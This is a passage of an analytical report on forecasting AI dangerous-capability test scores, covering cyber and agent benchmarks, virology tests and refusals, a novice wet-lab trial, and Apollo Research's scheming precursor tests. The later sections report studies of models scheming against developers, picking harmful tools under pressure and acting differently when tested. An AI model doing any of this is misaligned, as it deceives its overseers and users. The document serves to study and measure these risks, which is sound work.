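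The researchers then forecast scores on the agent tests SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, and METR's time-horizon suite uses five of them. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution, so a model can score above 1 by beating the expert's solution.

They ran 17 models on the first two tests using a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. METR supplied the RE-Bench scores. They fitted a curve to these results to get the low-elicitation forecast. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the best scores from public leaderboards, which other teams had achieved with more elaborate agents. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public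 one, a gap three times as large as the typical back-test error.

Models with nearly the same chat rating can also have quite different raw scores. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ratings of 1285 and 1284, but GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 33%. On Cybench they scored 12.5% and 20%. Any curve that predicts scores from ratings gives these two models nearly the same prediction, so it must miss at least one of their SWE-bench scores by about 6 points. The gap fits the "Claudiness" that Burnham found.

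On Cybench, 20% was also the highest score any model achieved with the simple agent. The low-elicitation forecast of 55% therefore came entirely from the part of the S-curve above the data, which low scores barely constrain.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores measured by the end of 2025, along with the median guesses of 421 people surveyed on the same tests about a year earlier.

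| Test | Best score at the start of 2025 | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts were 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. Both were more accurate than assuming the best score would not change, which would have missed by 9 and 47 points, respectively. The low-elicitation forecasts are harder to judge because a fair check would run the same simple agent on models from late 2025, and the best published scores come from stronger set-ups.

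That problem affects RE-Bench most, because it has only a low-elicitation forecast. The measured score of 1.13 is far above the forecast of 0.73, but elicitation may explain some of the difference. The score is also Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven problems, and the full test might have given a different result. Pimpale and colleagues had expected models to reach 1, the expert level, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro reached it about a year before the central date. That is within the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

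The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted them mostly to models that improved through more pre-training, just as developers were turning to reasoning models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary from Apollo Research, the safety group where some of the researchers worked, notes that only some of the authors believed the estimates were too conservative. Reasoning models can explain why the Cybench forecast was too low, but not why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Elicitation may explain some of the difference. By early 2025 many teams had built special agents for SWE-bench Verified but few had done so for Cybench, so the "high" forecast for Cybench didn't allow for much of the improvement still available.

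Other forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that had never seen the expected fixes could score at most about 84%, which is below the forecast of 87%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September.

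With the top score at 82%, only about seven of Cybench's 40 tasks remain to separate stronger models, so it can't measure much of the next generation's improvement.

Many respondents to the survey's Cybench question thought that a high hacking score would bring a company under scrutiny and that companies would therefore avoid publishing one. Epoch AI gives this as one reason the median guess was 20 points too low. A high score did become public, which counts against assuming that developers always hide such results, but it doesn't show how many they hid.

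*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* used OpenAI's own set of hacking challenges because OpenAI's o3 had no public Cybench score at the time. On those challenges, o3 scored 58% and its predecessor o1 scored 23%. The survey's organisers concluded that o3 would beat o1 on Cybench by a considerable margin, but they gave no numerical estimate.

### The length of cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks cyber ability with a time horizon like METR's. Its test suite has self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Human experts have been timed on over a third of the tasks, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. AISI then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

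Every model gets at most 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The cap keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and found that performance would probably keep improving with more.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one.

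Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't say by how much, because the suite was too easy for them. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. Without the token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

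AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single earlier result was driving the trend. The forecast could still be wrong for new models that broke from the trend, which is the case that matters when forecasting unreleased models.

Two other estimates are close to AISI's. AISI used METR's software time horizons to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models on hacking tasks with ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. The starting date matters about as much as the choice of tasks. A forecaster who fitted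 the data since 2019 would predict growth of 2.3 times a year, instead of the 4.3 times predicted from the data since 2024.

### From a trend to one unreleased model

AISI fits its trend to the most capable models at each date and warns that the curve is not a prediction. To apply it to one unreleased model, a forecaster must estimate how close that model will be to the leading models. AISI found that one open-weight model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short cyber tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks, which put it 4 to 7 months behind the leading models. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that far behind has an expected horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter than the leader's.

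A leading model can also jump well above the trend, as Mythos Preview did, and such a jump can't be predicted from the release date alone. The jump may look even larger on a test that counts only complete success, because steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden rise in the published result. For example, AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones has 32 steps. If we assume for simplicity that the steps are independent, a model that completes each step 90% of the time would finish the whole attack in 3% of attempts, and one that completes each step 98% of the time would finish it in 52%.

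AISI saw an even sharper rise in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months preparing the network and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. According to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, the British AI minister said the test was originally expected to remain unsolved until 2027.

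Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the result as a measure of danger. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The router made the test easier than AISI had planned, but probably for the older GPT-5.6 Sol too. It may therefore explain why the Astra models succeeded so soon, but it does not explain well the gap between them and GPT-5.6 Sol.

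Trends are still useful as a first guess for a leading model when nothing else is known, and as a check on other forecasts. If an estimate from seed scores is far above the trend, the forecaster should look for a reason, such as cherry-picked benchmarks or a new training method.

### Placing a new model in a human ranking

Chatbot Arena ratings need many human votes, which a new model hasn't yet received. Language models can instead compare the new model's answers with those of older models quickly and cheaply. But their judgments don't always match people's. For instance, a language model might rate longer answers higher, and so rank a wordy model too high.

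Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, correct for this with a method called ANCHOR. It relies on older models that both people and AI judges have compared. The chance that a person prefers model 1 to model 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' scores on the human scale. This is the Arena formula in other units, with one unit of θ worth about 174 rating points. For an AI judge, the formula becomes

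P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c(θ₁ − θ₂) + h)))

The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about. The term h is the judge's bias, which depends on features of the two answers, such as length and formatting.

ANCHOR first estimates the older models' scores from the human votes. It then fits each judge's c and h to that judge's verdicts on the same models. Finally, it finds the score for the new model that best explains the judges' verdicts on its answers. A correction allows for errors in the earlier steps and gives an interval around the score.

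In an invented example, a judge prefers the new model's answers to those of an older model with a score of 0 in 70% of comparisons. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85. The older comparisons show that the judge adds 0.4 for the new model's longer answers and that its c is 0.9. The corrected score is

(0.85 − 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.5

so people should prefer the new model about 62% of the time, not 70%.

The correction depends on each judge treating the new model as it treated the old ones. The new model's answers may be longer or more formatted on average, but their features must stay within the range seen before. If a judge has a bias that the recorded features don't capture, the new model can be placed wrongly. Zhou and colleagues found this in simulations that left out a preference for long answers. Cohort shift therefore affects this method too, through the judges' biases rather than the relation between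 two tests.

In the main ranking simulation, ten older models had equally spaced scores and the new model belonged halfway between two neighbours. With a gap of 0.1 between neighbours (about 17 points on the Arena scale), ANCHOR found the exact position 40.6% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a simpler method using the same judge corrections. With a gap of 0.4 (about 69 points), ANCHOR found it 85.0% of the time. Exact placement was therefore reliable only when the older models were fairly easy to tell apart. More AI verdicts would help only up to a point, because the older models' positions still depend on a limited number of human votes.

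The researchers also used real Chatbot Arena data on 20 models, hiding the human votes for one model at a time. ANCHOR's placements were off by 0.55 positions on average, compared with 0.85 for the next best method. The error in its scores was about 0.18 units, or 32 rating points. In the hypothetical cyber forecast above, a rating 32 points too high would raise the prediction from 50% to 65%. ANCHOR's 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models, though those scores are also estimates.

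An outsider can use ANCHOR only if the new model's answers are available. It could help in the weeks after a release, before enough people have voted, but not with a model the developer hasn't released.

Even a perfectly predicted rank may not show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Arena voters judge everyday answers, and two models with the same rating can differ on hacking, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A ranking on the hacking test itself would be better, but a model ranked between one that scored 30% and one that scored 60% could still be on either side of a 50% threshold. For a model at the top of the ranking, rank sets no upper limit on the score. A forecaster who had correctly ranked GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol would have known that Astra was more likely to solve Zero Energy, but not that Astra would solve it in every completed run and Sol in none.

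## Virology and biology scores: expert forecasts, refusals and a laboratory trial

One of the few virology forecasts that can be checked came from people's judgement, whereas the methods described so far all start from a table of earlier scores. Biologists, biosecurity specialists and practised forecasters estimated when an AI model would match a strong team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Most expected this to happen after 2030, but a model did it by April 2025.

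### How the virology test works

The full VCT has 322 questions on knowledge that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

Because a model must find every right answer to get a question right, a small gain in knowledge can raise the score a lot. Suppose each question lists five statements and a model's errors on them are independent. A model that gets 74% of the statements right would get 22% of the questions right, which is about the expert average. At 85% of the statements, it would get 44% of the questions right. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that this is better than 94% of expert virologists.

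Scores labelled "VCT" don't all come from the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions but tests its model only on the 107 that need no image. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107. Reed and colleagues note that the developers' reports for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early question set. A forecaster should therefore group the scores by version before fitting anything to them.

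### A forecast for after 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. One question asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

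Most participants expected a model to match the top human team only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare models with the human teams, and found that o3 had already matched the top team. The forecast was at least five years too late, and the superforecasters made much the same mistake as the experts.

The error matters because the experts had associated this result with a much higher risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of one with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. They had expected AI to take years to reach that level.

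To answer the question, participants had to estimate how well current models would do, how fast models were improving, and how well the best human team would do. For example, a forecaster who expected the best model to score 25%, models to gain 4 points a year, and the top team to score 45% would predict that AI would catch up in five years. If the best model actually scores 35% and the next one gains 9 points, AI catches up almost at once. Errors in either score also shift the predicted date more when expected progress is slow. At 4 points a year, an 8-point error moves the date by two years.

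The institute's results don't separate these three errors, but the institute concludes that the experts were underestimating what models could already do. Other results support this. Even the older o1 scored 35%, well above the average for individual experts. Progress was also fast. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models from a three-year period and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions had more than quadrupled.

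The participants also couldn't have looked up the team's score, because the institute measured it after the survey. The 22.1% average for individual experts was a poor guide to the team's score, since people in a team can correct each other's mistakes.

If the main error was about current models, running the test on them before the survey would have removed most of it. Statistical methods start from measured scores, so their figures for models already in the table can't be years out of date, though their predictions for new models may still be wrong.

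### An index for biology

In June 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard of its test results, covering models from nine companies over more than three years. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI to combine biology results into one number per model. SecureBio reports that leading models have passed the human expert baselines and that their scores are still rising.

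SecureBio tests every model with the same procedure and settings, which avoids discrepancies like the 15-point gap between o3's VCT scores in two formats.

An index of this kind could help when a developer has published only some of a model's biology scores. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions that it licenses its tests to several leading developers, so a company may well have an unpublished score on one of them. An index allows for differences in difficulty between tests, which copying the model's score from a similar test does not. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT and 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which SecureBio modelled on the VCT, so using one score to predict the other would have missed by nearly 13 points.

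Like Epoch's cyber index, SecureBio's index can't be used to predict results for a model that has no published scores in its field. SecureBio hasn't published a back-test with the index, so it is unclear how accurate its predictions would be.

### When the model won't answer

A released model may refuse to answer questions about dangerous biology. Before GPT-5.5's release, SecureBio tested two versions of it with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The newer version refused almost no questions on the VCT and the HPCT. Among the models SecureBio compared it with, GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the HPCT, and Claude Opus 4 had refused over 90% of the HPCT and more than half of SecureBio's molecular biology test.

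Counting each refusal as a wrong answer measures how much help an ordinary user would get. To estimate what the model knows, SecureBio also calculates a refusal-corrected score, which covers only the questions the model answered. By that measure, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT.

The corrected score equals the model's score on the full test only if the refused questions are as hard for it as the answered ones. The full score would be

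S = (1 − r)a + rb

where r is the share of questions refused, a is the score on the answered questions, and b is the score the model would have got on the refused ones. Nobody observes b. Counting refusals as wrong sets b to zero, and the refusal correction sets b equal to a.

The table shows how much this choice matters for an invented model that scores 70% on the questions it answers.

| Share refused | Refusals counted as wrong | Full score if b = 40% | Full score if b = 70% | Full score if b = 90% |
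|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 59% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| 35% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 7% | 43% | 70% | 88% |

At a 35% refusal rate, the hypothetical model would beat GPT-5.5's score of 64.7% only if it could correctly answer at least 55% of the questions it refused. At a 90% refusal rate, the answered questions provide almost no information about the full score.

SecureBio's results on World Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge, give a real example with fewer refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered and refused about 16%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 drops to 48%, below GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4 would be weaker on the full test only if it would have scored below about 32% on the questions it refused, 25 points worse than on the rest. That drop seems large, so GPT-5.4 was probably stronger.

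The same test gives some evidence on whether an ordinary model's result can replace a missing one for its Pro version, as OpenAI assumed for most of GPT-5's safety tests. After correcting for refusals, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%. The Pro score has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the true gap could be well below 7 points.

Refused questions may not be harder than answered ones, because models refuse questions that look hazardous, and a hazardous question can be easy. A forecaster can check this using another model that answered everything. If GPT-5.5 had scored 66% on the questions GPT-5.4 answered and 62% on the questions GPT-5.4 refused, the refused questions would be about 4 points harder. The forecaster could then set b at 66% for the invented model instead of 70%. With 35% of questions refused, its full score would be 68.6%. This method assumes that the same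 questions are hard for both models, and it requires results for each question, which outsiders rarely have.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as a refusal. On SecureBio's agent tests, in which the model uses software to do biological design tasks, GPT-5.5 often wrote that it couldn't help and then solved part of the task. On one task, every run included such a statement, but the model still earned points. SecureBio's correction excludes every run with a refusal statement, so that task had no runs left to score.

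Refusal rates also change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of prompts that test whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and answers harmless ones. During the three months the work took, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% because Google had added a filter. A forecaster who uses a refusal rate from one month to correct a score from another may therefore adjust the score by the wrong amount.

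Refusals can distort both the fit and the score used to check a forecast. If a cohort includes Opus 4's HPCT result with refusals counted as wrong, that score is below 10%, and a strong model enters the fit as a weak one. If a forecaster correctly predicts that a new model could score 60%, but the released version refuses 35% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right, the published score may be 39%. The prediction would then look 21 points too high.

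### Harmless-looking questions as a stand-in

Developers can avoid the refusal problem by testing a version of the model without safeguards, but they usually keep such versions private. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results from both before and after they add safeguards. The first result shows what someone could do with the model after getting round the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

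Bowen and colleagues suggest that outsiders who have only the released model use WMDP-Chem as a substitute. It has about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, written to test knowledge related to dangerous abilities while looking harmless enough for a model to answer. They found that released models refused almost none of the questions, so a model's score should be close to what it would get without safeguards.

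They applied this to four models and measured how often each one complied with 39 openly dangerous chemistry requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on the knowledge test, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15%. Someone who saw only the answers to the dangerous requests could easily have concluded that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o.

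To check the substitute, Bowen and colleagues retrained five open-weight Llama models so that they mostly stopped refusing. Refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from between 69 and 99% to 6% or less, while scores on the multiple-choice questions changed by at most 2 points. The two smallest models already scored close to what guessing would give on four-option questions, so their scores could hardly have fallen. The useful evidence comes from the other three, which scored between 52 and 66% before and after.

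This supports using the released model's multiple-choice score in place of the unsafeguarded model's score on the same questions, but it doesn't show that the score predicts performance on a harder test. When Bowen and colleagues asked the dangerous questions in open-ended form, the retrained models got at most 23% right, and removing the refusals didn't consistently raise their scores. The researchers have little confidence in the open-ended grading, so the low scores may partly reflect grading errors.

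Ho and Berg's more basic objection is that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory work. They consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk. If WMDP-Chem isn't saturated, a forecaster could still use it as a seed score for a stronger test.

### A low budget can look like low ability

Removing the safeguards doesn't guarantee that a test shows the model's best performance. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. In September, outside reviewers agreed that this was probably true, but argued that one of the automated tests, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, may have understated the model's ability.

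The model had a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the tokens cost about $50 and that such researchers earn $150 to $250 an hour. They also estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model, though the humans' pay alone would be 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. Equal spending isn't obviously the fairest comparison, and nobody has published a rerun with a larger budget. But models usually do better on hard tasks with more tokens, and the scores on this test still had room to rise.

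If Anthropic gave all its earlier models the same token budget, a line fitted to their results could predict the next published score quite well. But that score would only show what the model does with a million tokens, and a well-funded group could use far more. The reviewers recommend publishing scores at several budgets, which would let a forecaster estimate how much the score rises with a larger budget.

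Even with a perfect prediction of that score, an outsider might not have known what Anthropic would decide. The company relied mostly on experts' judgements of the model's advice and ideas. The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part.

### From test scores to laboratory work

People usually want a model's virology score to help them judge whether the model would help someone do dangerous work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of that question directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks without human guidance.

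The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with safety classifiers off. The researchers had chosen them partly for their VCT scores, and o3 had matched the top team of virologists. A forecaster who inferred from that score that novices could now do virologists' work would have been badly wrong about these participants.

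The models may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of it grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

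The interval is wide because very few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate seen in the internet group, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

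| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, but only 4 did, so that forecast was clearly too high. The trial gives much weaker evidence against the predicted ratios, because even 2.3 is inside the confidence interval. The virologists forecast the success rates least accurately, but the ratio of their two medians is closest to the pooled estimate of 1.4.

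People here overestimated how well novices would do with a model's help, although in the institute's earlier survey they had underestimated how well models would do on the VCT. The earlier mistake may justify higher forecasts of test scores, but it doesn't by itself justify higher forecasts of practical help.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the VCT's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though people who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells.

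The physical work seems to be an important part of the explanation. In a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers, participants did biology tasks entirely on a computer. Novices with AI consistently beat novices who had only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. A high test score may therefore be better evidence that a model can help with planning and analysis than that it can help with laboratory work.

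The trial also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain. But participants had only eight weeks to do the work and only four hours of training in using AI, so more time or practice might have improved their results.

A forecaster would need trials of several models with different VCT scores to convert a predicted score into an estimate of practical help. This trial's results can't be matched to even one model's score, because participants could switch between models and gained access to GPT-5 partway through. The results also apply to the models of mid-2025. GPT-5.5 later scored about 8 points higher than o3 on the VCT, and the trial can't show whether that improvement would help a novice. After seeing the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to complete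 the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

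## Scheming tests: easier versions as predictors of the full test

Outsiders usually have to predict from public scores, but evaluators can design a predictor in advance. A precursor evaluation is an easier test meant to signal that a dangerous ability is near. It measures something a model would need for that ability, so models should start to pass it before they pass the full test. AI companies often include precursors in their safety policies to give themselves time to prepare. If a company published a precursor score but not the full result, an outsider could use the precursor as a seed score.

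An AI system is scheming when it deceives or works against its developers or users to pursue a goal they don't share. Apollo Research checked how well easier tests, called precursors, predict results on its full scheming tests. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (Apollo Research, 2025) compares precursors that the group built in May 2024 with the scheming tests it released that December.

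The precursors tested self-reasoning and theory of mind. In the self-reasoning tests, a model could finish its task only by working out something about itself or its situation. In the theory-of-mind tests, it had to keep track of what another person knew. The later in-context scheming tests gave the model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how much help the instructions gave.

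The researchers ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models. A success rate based on 100 runs is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, so random variation between runs can't explain large prediction errors.

### Misses, false alarms and zeros

Suppose that evaluators run the full scheming tests only on models that score at least 0.3 on the precursors, and that any scheming score above 0.1 would worry them. A model with 0.2 on the precursors and 0.4 on scheming would be a miss, because nobody would run the full tests and find the problem. A model with 0.6 on the precursors and 0 on scheming would be a false alarm, which would lead only to some unnecessary testing.

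Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for a nearly trivial reason, such as a scheming threshold as high as 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs produced misses, and the researchers considered the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

They also checked whether the precursors were easier than the scheming tests. Models mostly scored higher on the precursors at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. The hard precursors usually depended on one unexpected insight, and even very capable models often scored zero without a hint.

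Finally, they fitted straight lines from precursor scores to scheming scores, both within and across difficulty levels, and the R² values were low. Within a difficulty level, precursor scores predicted scheming scores better at the easy level than at the medium or hard level. Overall, the easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were unhelpful or misleading.

The hardest precursor can predict worse than an easier one, even though it seems closest to the full test. In an invented example, five models score 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60% on the full test. On the easy precursor they score 20, 35, 50, 60 and 90%, which puts them in the right order. On the hard precursor the middle model scores 10% and the others score zero, so it can't separate the model that schemes 5% of the time from the one that schemes 60% of the time. A line fitted to the hard precursor's scores slopes slightly downwards,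 so a higher precursor score would predict less scheming.

An evaluator in May 2024 would have predicted the scheming scores less accurately than these results suggest. Apollo Research could tell which versions predicted best only because it already had those scores.

### Twenty-two models and a mixed target

Apollo Research describes its work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and advises against drawing broad conclusions from it. The note covers only one group's tests, and the researchers think both sets of tests could be much better. Other precursor tests might not have the same problems.

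The note also covers only 22 models, which limits what it can show. The precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a general capability score, while the scheming scores correlated at 0.412, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the usual 95% interval around 0.412 runs from about zero to 0.71.

A correlation r can be converted into a prediction error. If a forecaster fits a straight line, the typical error is

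√(1 − r²)

times the error from guessing the average for every model. Among these 22 models, general capability would reduce the error by 42% for the precursors but by only 9% for the scheming tests. The precursors may therefore have measured mostly general capability. The note doesn't report whether they predicted scheming any better than a general capability score would have.

The poor predictions may be partly due to the scheming tests themselves. The researchers designed the precursors to measure ability, but a scheming score also depends on whether the model is inclined to scheme, so even a perfect measure of ability would predict it badly. The poor predictions are therefore weaker evidence against a precursor for hacking, where the full test mainly measures ability.

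Apollo Research recommends measuring the ability in question directly where possible, and trying to build a test for it before relying on a precursor. An outsider can't follow this advice when the developer holds the only copy of the test or the model, but can still avoid treating a low precursor score as evidence that the score on the full test would be low.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

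Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, published in June 2025, two weeks before the note, explains why the group's scheming scores were hard to interpret. The researchers had originally told models to pursue their goals above all else, expecting this to override the models' own inclinations so that the scores would measure only ability. A score above zero shows that a model has some ability to scheme, but if one model scores 0.7 and another 0.3, the whole difference could come from their inclinations.

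More capable models schemed more on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. Some newer models schemed significantly less on one task and significantly more on another.

Two versions of Claude Opus 4 are the clearest example of the difficulty. The released version schemed about half as often as an early version when the researchers gave no strong instruction to pursue a goal, but with that instruction their rates did not differ significantly. The two versions presumably had similar general capability, so a forecast based on capability would have given them nearly the same scheming rate.

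Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to separate tendency from ability. They gave models simulated tools in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself). In each scenario, they told the model that either a safe tool or a harmful one could complete the task, and warned it against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors, and the researchers added pressures such as a deadline. Choosing a tool took little skill, so the choice mainly reflected what the model was inclined to do.

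OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool in 15.8% of cases when the tool's name sounded harmful and in 59.3% when it sounded harmless. The tool's function, the warnings and the model's capability were the same in both conditions, so no capability score could have predicted both results. Sehwag and colleagues found that, across models, general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to choose harmful tools. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

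However, some tests described as safety tests are easy to predict from capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of models. MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average of 0.68 between two ordinary capability benchmarks. Other safety benchmarks had low correlations, and the researchers found it hard to tell in advance which ones would. A forecaster should therefore measure the correlation on earlier models instead of inferring it from what a test is supposed to measure.

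### Too little or too much

Another difficulty is that a score doesn't always steadily rise or fall as a tendency gets stronger. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second choice is best. A model does worse if it is so cautious that it takes the $10 or so reckless that it tries for the $500.

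The S-curve used for capabilities can't describe this, because it only rises. The researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

p = A / [(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))]

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a is the steepness, and A is a constant that makes the peak 100%. If u is very large, the falling curve disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary S-curve.

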